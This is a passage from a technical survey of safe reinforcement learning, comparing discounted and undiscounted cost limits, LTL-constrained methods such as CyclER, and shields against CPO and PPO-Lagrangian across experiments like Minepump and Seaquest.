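0.1γ² / (1 − 0.9γ³),

which is 0.236 at γ = 0.9. A limit of 0.25 therefore accepts this policy. Since it also earns the most discounted reward, the constraint has no effect at all.

A higher discount factor helps only if the danger is common. For a common danger, the cost rises from 0.77 at γ = 0.99 to 0.97 at γ = 0.999. At a risk of one in a million, the cost stays close to 0, as the loss does in discounted LTL.

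A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem either. With a limit of 0.1, the linear programme's policy goes fast on a third of its visits to the corridor, so it also falls with probability 1. The robot can meet any limit above 0 by going fast rarely enough, but if it keeps going fast with a fixed probability, it will eventually fall.

A limit on expected cost can also hide rare, severe failures, because it averages over runs. A limit of 25 is met equally by a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every run and one that incurs 250 in a tenth of runs and nothing in the rest. In *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) argue that such limits are difficult to set and interpret, and inappropriate when safety is critical.

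### Stronger constraints

The most direct remedy is to leave the cost undiscounted. If a fall incurs a one-time cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the probability of ever falling. Long-run averages also work if the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step in the pit, because the expected average cost then equals that probability too. *ACPO* (2023) extends the trust-region approach to average costs.

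However, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the best policy may need memory when rewards are discounted and costs are not. Suppose the dock robot may fall with probability at most 0.1. A policy that depends only on the current state can never go fast if it keeps making trips, so it earns at most 1.76 at γ = 0.9. A policy that goes fast once and slowly from then on falls with probability exactly 0.1 and earns 1.88.

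State augmentation gives the agent memory by adding a number to the state. Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) uses this number to track accumulated cost and reshape the reward. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as motor wear, because the agent can become more careful as its allowance runs out. It doesn't help the dock robot, whose accumulated cost is 0 until it falls. A violation budget avoids this problem because it counts the risk of an action whether or not an accident happens.

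Chance constraints limit the probability of a high cost instead of its average. *TRC* (2023) uses a related measure, conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst runs. In the example with a cost of 250 in a tenth of runs, the average over the worst 10% is 250, so the policy violates a limit of 25. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO and is named after Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a cost exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more at 1/(1 + k²), whatever the distribution. For this bound to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below 5%, the mean must be about 4.4 standard deviations below the limit.

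These constraints can still miss late failures if the cost is discounted. At γ = 0.9, a fall after step 13 adds less than 0.25 to the cost, so the always-fast robot has a discounted cost above 0.25 in only 34% of runs, although it falls in all of them.

A designer can also limit the cost in every state the agent visits, rather than the total cost. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy such constraints with high probability, using a trust region, recovery steps and a line search, as CPO does. Another option is to have a neural network predict a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks make oscillation worse, partly because a high multiplier at a hazardous state also raises the multipliers of safe states nearby. Its method adds immediate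 feedback to counter the multiplier's delay.

ACQL, the method of Manganaris and colleagues, constrains the lowest safety margin in a run. A limit of 0 on this margin means the same in every task, so it needs no tuning, whereas they had to test four limits for the version with summed costs. But the constraint applies to the expected value of the lowest margin. If the margin is −1 in the pit and 1 elsewhere, any policy with less than a 50% chance of ever falling satisfies the constraint.

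### Liveness as a constraint

None of these limits on cost requires progress, so all of them accept the robot that never leaves the dock.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues make the whole LTL formula the constraint. Their method searches for the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The cost is the expected total before the run settles into its final behaviour, plus a weighted average cost per step afterwards. Only runs that satisfy the formula count towards it.

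One of their examples shows why using costs alone is awkward. A computer has to send packets without interference. On one route, a hacker reads every packet but passes it on. On the other, the hacker steals packets with probability p and otherwise leaves them alone. The formula "always safe" favours the second route because only that route can succeed. If R is the recurring cost of a received packet and S that of a stolen one, the routes have average costs of R and pS + (1 − p)R. To give the second route the lower average cost, the designer would have to assign a higher cost to a received packet than to a stolen one.

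The method assumes a simulator that can start in any state, a known lower bound on p_min, and costs that are always positive. It has three stages:

1. Sample each state-action pair often enough to learn the transition graph, and find the accepting end components.
2. In each component, find the cheapest way to behave in the long run, and mix in a small probability of every other action that stays inside the component.
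3. Find the cheapest policy among those most likely to reach one of these components.

Without the random actions in the second stage, the agent might settle into a low-cost loop that never visits a marked state. These actions can be rare enough to add almost nothing to the average cost.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within chosen errors of the best satisfaction probability and the best cost. The number of samples in the third stage grows with the inverse fourth power of the error in satisfaction probability times the inverse square of the error in cost, so halving both errors multiplies it by 64.

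In the 2022 experiments, a Pac-Man player had to collect food and always avoid a ghost. The method found a good policy with about 11 samples per state-action pair, but the policy had no guarantee because the theory required about 350 just to identify the accepting components.

As with STARs, the guarantee doesn't limit delay. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding deadlines to the formula or lowering the cost of policies that return to a marked state quickly. Changing the costs this way doesn't weaken the LTL constraint.

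### Cycle experience replay

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) brings LTL constraints to neural networks and continuous states. Its method maximises R + λV, where R is the ordinary discounted reward and V is the value of visits to marked states under eventual discounting.

They prove that a large enough λ makes the constraint take priority. Suppose the highest V exceeds that of every policy with a lower V by more than some gap ε. Then any λ above

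(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

gives a policy with the highest V, where R_max and R_min bound the reward per step. For the dock robot with a reward of 1 per wait and both discount factors at 0.99, the best deterministic policy has V = 99 and the fast one has V = 8.2. The gap is about 91, so any λ above 1.1 is enough. If policies may be random, though, the gap disappears. A robot that goes fast with a tiny probability comes arbitrarily close to 99 and still falls eventually. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a designer often can't check the assumption, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

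Sparse rewards are a bigger problem here than when the formula is the only objective, because a learner that never reaches a marked state just follows the ordinary reward. Cycle experience replay (CyclER) rewards partial progress. Before training, it lists the automaton's paths from the initial state to a marked state, and the cycles that lead from one marked state to the next. After each episode, it calculates how far the agent got along each path and cycle, and assigns rewards according to the one with the most progress.

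For example, an agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. In one run, it reaches red and then green. The path red, green, yellow has three transitions, so the two visits earn a reward of ⅓ each, or ⅔ in total. Another path requires yellow and green at the same time and would give a reward of only ½ for reaching red. CyclER therefore uses the three-step path. It rewards each transition only once until the agent reaches a marked state, so the agent can't collect rewards by going back and forth.

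Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, Voloshin and colleagues' 2023 method for replaying transitions with different automaton states. Each cell gives the average number of visits to a marked state, followed by the ordinary reward.

| Method | FlatWorld (coloured regions) | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| LCER | 0 (103.4) | 0 (−3.8) | 0 (118.8) |
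| LCER, trained on the formula only | 0.8 (30.8) | 0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |

LCER with both objectives earned more reward in all three domains by ignoring the task. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER also rewarded the robot for getting closer to its next goal, using distance measures the designer supplied. When Shah and colleagues trained CyclER on the formula alone in FlatWorld, it made slightly more visits (2.2), but its ordinary reward fell to 27.4.

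The choice of λ had a sharp effect. In FlatWorld, the policy made no visits at λ = 100 or 200, but about two at 300 and 400. An average of two or three visits in a finite run is weak evidence that the agent would keep making visits forever. CyclER helps little if the formula has no intermediate steps, as with FG x when there is no measure of how close x is to being true.

### When soft constraints are enough

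The strongest argument for soft constraints is that methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO need no transition graph, p_min or backup controller, so they can be used where the other methods cannot. They also work with continuous actions and large neural networks, and the designer can easily add a cost function to an existing training program.

A learner that adjusts its penalty weight in response to violations has to commit some. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the constraint limit for most of its training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot that can break itself or hurt someone.

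Training for longer doesn't guarantee that the final policy is acceptable. If the designer stops the dock robot's training at an arbitrary late update, the final policy has a 42% chance of being the one that always goes fast. Testing the policy before deployment can reveal this, but the cost curve alone may not, because the average cost over many updates is on target.

Soft constraints are therefore best suited to quantities whose average is what matters, such as energy use or motor wear, because a little too much in one week can be offset by less in the next. A fall into the pit can't be offset, so the designer should use a hard restriction for that part of the specification wherever enough is known to build one.

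## How the methods compare in experiments

Experiments can show how much a designer gains by using a shield instead of a limit on expected cost, but the results are hard to interpret because the two methods usually start from different information. For example, an agent whose shield encodes the location of a pit will fall in less often than an agent that has to find the pit, even if the second agent has the better algorithm.

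### What a fair comparison has to fix

In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2025 tests of the violation-budget shield, the shield was given the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about these dangers from their cost signals. To equalize what the methods know, a test could give all three β(s), the lowest achievable risk from each state s. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian could then use β(s) as a cost that indicates danger before an accident happens.

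The sample budget should include the samples used to build the shield. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues drew up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair to build their robust shields. At that maximum, a grid world with 900 states and four actions would require 72 million simulator steps. In the earlier tests, a learner on a grid of this size trained for 100,000 steps, so a learning curve that starts after the shield is built would leave out nearly all of the data.

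The ranking can also depend on when the experimenter measures safety. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield became reliable only once its models were accurate. Violations before then matter if the designer is training a real machine, but may not matter in a simulator.

Experiments need a rule for scoring liveness in finite episodes. Suppose one dock robot always goes slowly and another makes a single delivery and then waits forever. If an episode counts as a success once the robot reaches the goal, both robots get nearly perfect scores. Counting visits to the goal distinguishes them, since the first robot makes about 200 deliveries in 1,000 steps. But a count can't distinguish the first robot from one that stops delivering just after the episode ends.

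Repeating the test with longer episodes makes the longest gap between visits stronger evidence, though still not proof. When episodes lengthen from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the slow robot's longest gap rises from about 19 steps to about 26 on average, while the gap for the robot that stops after one delivery grows tenfold.

### Common measures and how they mislead

On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the recovery-based shield had a return (total reward in an episode) of 1,000 and no violations, but it overrode the learner at every step, so the learner contributed nothing to this result. CPO had a return of 1,005 and stayed safe with probability 0.976.

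The override rate, the share of steps at which the shield replaces the learner's action, would have shown this. But a low override rate is not always a good sign. In one of Georgescu and colleagues' tests, a shield that enforced only one of two rules overrode 1% of actions, and every episode broke the specification.

The measured rate of safety violations depends on what the experimenter counts. In the same work, an unshielded agent played Seaquest, where a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The agent had oxygen left in 98% of training steps, but it was in the winning region, where it could still guarantee surfacing in time, in only 74% of steps. It completed only 19% of episodes without running out of oxygen.

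The success rate is the share of episodes that satisfy the specification, and it can favour agents whose episodes end early. In Seaquest, for example, an agent never runs out of oxygen if enemies destroy its submarine quickly. Georgescu and colleagues suspect that this is why their unshielded agent spent more time in the winning region at deployment than two agents with inaccurate shields.

A perfect success rate is also weaker evidence of safety when there are fewer test episodes. The robust shields were tested on only 45 episodes per setting. If all 45 are safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence. With 200 safe episodes, the limit is 1.5%.

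A low violation rate is also weak evidence that a method works if the task already rewards safe behaviour. One of the Seaquest specifications in Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG experiments requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. This is close to ideal play, and a learner with no safety constraint also had few violations.

### Test beds

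Most comparisons involving shields use grid worlds and similar small tasks because their exact transition probabilities are available. The table lists the tasks used in the 2025 tests of the violation-budget shield.

| Task | States | Steps per episode | Training steps | Permitted violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
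| Colour bomb, larger grid | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a buffer of data packets and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. It may use the fast setting in at most half the steps. In the colour-bomb tasks, the agent must reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and in bridge crossing it must get past a lava field. The state count for Pacman excludes the coins.

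MASA-Safe-RL, a software library whose developers include Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, collects tasks of this kind. Some of its safety requirements forbid certain states, and others need an automaton. The library also contains versions of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery floors, actions that may randomly repeat, and moving opponents. The extended version, MiniGridSafe, also generates a formal model of each environment automatically. A second tool, the Python library TempestPy, computes the risk of every action in the model and uses the results to build a shield. Previously, users had to write this model by hand and connect the shield to their training program themselves.

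Experiments in MiniGridSafe can't show what happens when a designer's model is wrong, because the model always matches the environment. Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded PPO in two of these environments, with five runs each. In the first, the agent may slip towards lava with probability 0.1. With shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001 per action, the agent earned high reward early and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell throughout training.

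As with a δ-shield, these limits apply to each action separately, so they don't cap the total risk.

In the second environment, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield allows no risk of capture. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. The opponent in the test follows a fixed route, but the shield guards against the worst move an opponent could make at every step, so it also protects the agent from cleverer opponents.

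Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are better suited to constrained optimisation. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur costs when they touch hazards. These tasks don't come with a transition graph, so a method that needs one can't be tested on them unless somebody builds it. The choice of test bed can therefore favour one family of methods over another.

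Atari games fall in between. The agent sees only the screen, but the experimenter can add logical labels such as the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and whether a diver is waiting.

Few of these test beds measure liveness. The colour-bomb and bridge tasks end when the agent reaches a rewarding zone, so they never require it to return. In Safety Gym's goal task, a new goal appears after each success, so the cumulative reward reflects repeated progress, but no formula checks it. Georgescu and colleagues' specification for Seaquest includes repeated rescues, but their success rate doesn't count the rescues. The tests of STARs and CyclER counted repeated visits, and the test of ACQL required one complete loop.

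### Minepump, where an assumption breaks

Georgescu and colleagues' study of GR(1) repair compares the methods most directly. Its first task, Minepump, tests fixed controllers, shielded learners and constrained learners in the same mine environment.

The agent switches a pump on and off. Water flows in irregular bursts, methane comes and goes, and electricity is sometimes four times as expensive as at other times. The agent receives a penalty for pumping, switching the pump and high water. High water and methane never coincide during training but sometimes do at deployment, and then the rules "pump after high water" and "don't pump after methane" conflict.

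Each learner trained for 200,000 steps with ten random seeds and was then tested on 20 episodes. The shielded learner was DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Controller | Success in training | Success at deployment | Reward at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
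| DQN without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| DQN with the original shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

The adaptive shield and the repaired fixed controller both complied in every test episode, but the shielded learner earned 253 more points than the controller. Since both followed the repaired rules, this difference shows the benefit of learning.

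Comparing the two shielded DQN agents isolates the effect of the repair. Both were trained in the same way, and their shields permit the same actions until high water and methane first coincide. The original shield then has no permitted action left and allows any action, while the adaptive shield repairs its rules and continues shielding. The repair raised success from 0 to 1. Reward was 18 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance, given standard errors of 10 and 7.

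The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is less informative about the algorithms. Both learned to comply perfectly in a mine where high water and methane never coincided, so their training data contained no conflict between the two rules and no basis for preferring one. They also received no signal when the conditions later changed. The adaptive shield had both rules as formulas, a list of assumptions and a monitor that reported the first broken assumption. A better test of constrained optimisation would include some conflicts in training and penalise violations of the repaired rules.

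The success measure is also strict, because a single violation makes an episode fail. At deployment, CPO stayed in the winning region for 93% of steps. DQN with the original shield did so for 99% of steps but still failed every episode.

Success here means satisfying the repaired specification, which gives the methane rule priority. Georgescu and colleagues had to weaken the original specification because no controller can obey both rules when they conflict. But their choice of priority favours their own shield, which enforces exactly the formulas that define success. If the flood rule had priority instead, leaving the pump off during a conflict would count as a violation.

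The success rate doesn't cover the liveness requirement that high water must always recede eventually.

### Seaquest, where safe agents earn little

In Seaquest, the broken assumption is that oxygen falls at a fixed rate. At deployment, the rate doubles partway through a dive. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with five seeds, and the shielded learners used PPO.

| Agent | Training score | Success at deployment | Deployment score |
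|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| PPO, shield based on oxygen alone | 377 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| PPO, original shield | 224 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| PPO, shield repaired in advance | 262 | 1.00 | 75.6 |
| PPO, adaptive shield | 225 | 1.00 | 58.8 |
| CPO | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 1.00 | 22.5 |

Unlike in Minepump, the constrained methods stayed safe at deployment, but they scored much lower than the adaptive shield. The 36-point gap between the adaptive shield and PPO-Lagrangian is only about 1.5 times its standard error (the two scores have standard errors of 20 and 12, respectively). The gap in training scores, 225 against 20, is far too large to be due to chance.

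CPO scored 20 in training and at deployment, with a standard error of 0 both times. This suggests all five runs learned the same minimal behaviour. Success measures only whether agents followed the oxygen rule, so the table doesn't show whether these agents managed their oxygen well or lost to an enemy early.

The training settings may explain part of the gap. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian collected 20,000 steps of data before each policy update, which gives 500 rounds in 10 million steps. The shielded learners collected 1,024 steps at a time, which gives almost 9,800 rounds.

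PPO-Lagrangian also started with a multiplier of 10, a step size of 0.1 and a cost limit of 0.01. Under the plain update rule, each round without a violation lowers the multiplier by only 0.001. After 500 such rounds it would still be 9.5, so the agent would have trained with a heavy, almost constant penalty. Georgescu and colleagues list the same values for Minepump. A lower starting multiplier or a larger step size might have produced a less cautious policy.

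The adaptive shield and the one repaired in advance differ mainly in whether the designer knew about the faster oxygen loss before deployment. The shield repaired in advance scored 17 points higher in deployment, but this difference is well within the error. Discovering the change during deployment may therefore have made little difference, since the submarine still had time to surface.

### Shields against constrained learners

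The 2025 tests compared the violation-budget shield with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the tasks listed above. The shielded agent stayed within the permitted violation probability throughout training. It converged within 100,000 steps on every task, and its reward approached the maximum of 1 in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint, but neither reached a good reward on every task.

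The supplied knowledge mattered a lot in bridge crossing. The shortest route passes the lava, so a safe agent has to take a detour. Plain PPO found the short route immediately. The shielded learner could use the supplied knowledge to rule out dangerous moves from the start and only had to find the detour, although this took it much longer than PPO needed for the direct route. The constrained learners also had to discover where the lava was and how often the agent slipped. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very restrictive.

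Goodall and Belardinelli compared their recovery-based shield with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two older shields, model predictive shielding (MPS) and DMPS, on ten continuous tasks. MPS simulates taking an action and then following a backup controller. DMPS replaces the fixed backup controller with a planner that also accounts for progress on the task. Each cell below gives the return at the end of training, followed by the observed probability of staying safe.

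| Task (safety guaranteed by the recovery shield) | Recovery shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed (0.98) | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car (0.90) | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle course (0.98) | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
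| Road with a speed limit (0.99) | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.8 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Hopper (0.90) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

Among the methods with no observed violations, the recovery shield had the highest return on seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. Several of its leads over DMPS are small compared with the errors. On the second obstacle course, for example, the recovery shield's return was 22.9 ± 5.8 and DMPS's was 20.2 ± 13.9.

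Goodall and Belardinelli state that the comparison is unfair in both directions. Their shield had a backup controller and an invariant set, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian lacked. But MPS and DMPS had access to the exact dynamics and ran in simplified versions of the tasks, without disturbances or sensor noise.

The ranking also depends on how much safety the designer requires. In the cart task, the recovery shield guarantees a safety probability of 0.98. CPO's observed probability was also 0.980, with nearly five times the return. A designer who required only 98% might prefer CPO, but CPO offers no guarantee, and another training run might fall short. In the road task, PPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit in every test and still earned slightly less than the shield, which may mean that its settings were poor.

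The recovery shield's policy also learned to balance the pole with less than a tenth of the data that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian needed. This advantage may not come from the shield, because the policy also trained on simulated runs in a learned model and the other two did not. Training CPO in the same learned model could separate the effect of the shield from that of the simulated runs.

### Holding the knowledge fixed

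RECREG earned higher rewards than the violation-budget shield. Both had the exact transition probabilities, so the difference must come from the algorithms or from how well each one trained. The size of the difference is uncertain in some tasks. In bridge crossing it was only one standard error, and in media streaming RECREG may have earned more partly by taking more risk.

The RECREG experiments also compare shielding with constrained optimisation when no method is given a model. Goodall and Belardinelli built three agents on DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on the predictions. One agent used RECREG, another used an older shield, and the third used an augmented Lagrangian method, a form of constrained optimisation. On two Seaquest specifications with five seeds each, RECREG had the highest returns and a low violation rate. This suggests that a shield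 can be useful even without extra knowledge about the system, but its safety then depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.

The robust-shielding experiments instead vary what is known about the system and keep the rest nearly the same. All four versions trained PPO behind a violation-budget shield. One shield had the true probabilities, and another treated the observed frequencies as true. The other two used probability ranges, with either a known graph or a known p_min. As the samples increased, the rewards of the two range-based versions approached those of the version with the true probabilities. In their worst cases, there were too few samples to build a shield, and a comparison of average rewards would leave these cases out.

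In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the algorithm, using an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They compared three ways of using verified safety information: replacing an unsafe action, moving it to the nearest safe one, and removing all unsafe actions from the choice. Replacement performed best, although it was comparatively simple. Penalising the learner whenever the safety check intervened also improved training. These results concern two stabilisation tasks and predate the other experiments in this comparison, so they are mainly of historical interest.

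### The missing common test

None of these studies compares dynamic programming, Monte Carlo estimation, shields and constrained optimisation on a single task. Goodall and Belardinelli's study of RECREG comes closest. RECREG's exact mode uses dynamic programming, and its model-based mode can estimate risks from sampled runs. They compared two of RECREG's modes with seven other methods on small tasks, using ten seeds. The other methods included CPO, two Lagrangian methods, two methods that build LTL requirements into the reward, and Recovery RL, which also learns a backup policy.

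Both RECREG modes met the required safety probability in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger tasks. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. But the exact mode's figures come from a separate comparison with the violation-budget shield. Also, all the specifications concern safety.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments with tree search included no constrained learner, and the game was too large for dynamic programming. A test of all the methods would need a moderately sized task, such as the 900-state colour-bomb grid, and a goal that the agent must keep revisiting. It would also have to give every method the same facts about the system and count all simulator steps, including those used to build a shield.

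In each of these recent comparisons between families, the people who developed the favoured method also ran the experiment. Belardinelli is an author of the GR(1) study, the two recovery-based shields and both papers on violation budgets. The people who ran RECREG's experiments had also helped to develop the violation-budget shield, so they had the expertise to run it properly. But much of this work relies on MASA-Safe-RL, and an error in one of its baselines could affect several papers.

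An independent test would be most useful for the constrained methods because their results depend heavily on the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues, who didn't develop the methods they tested, tried many fixed multipliers. Doing the same on Seaquest would show whether any multiplier lets PPO-Lagrangian match the adaptive shield's score without running out of oxygen.
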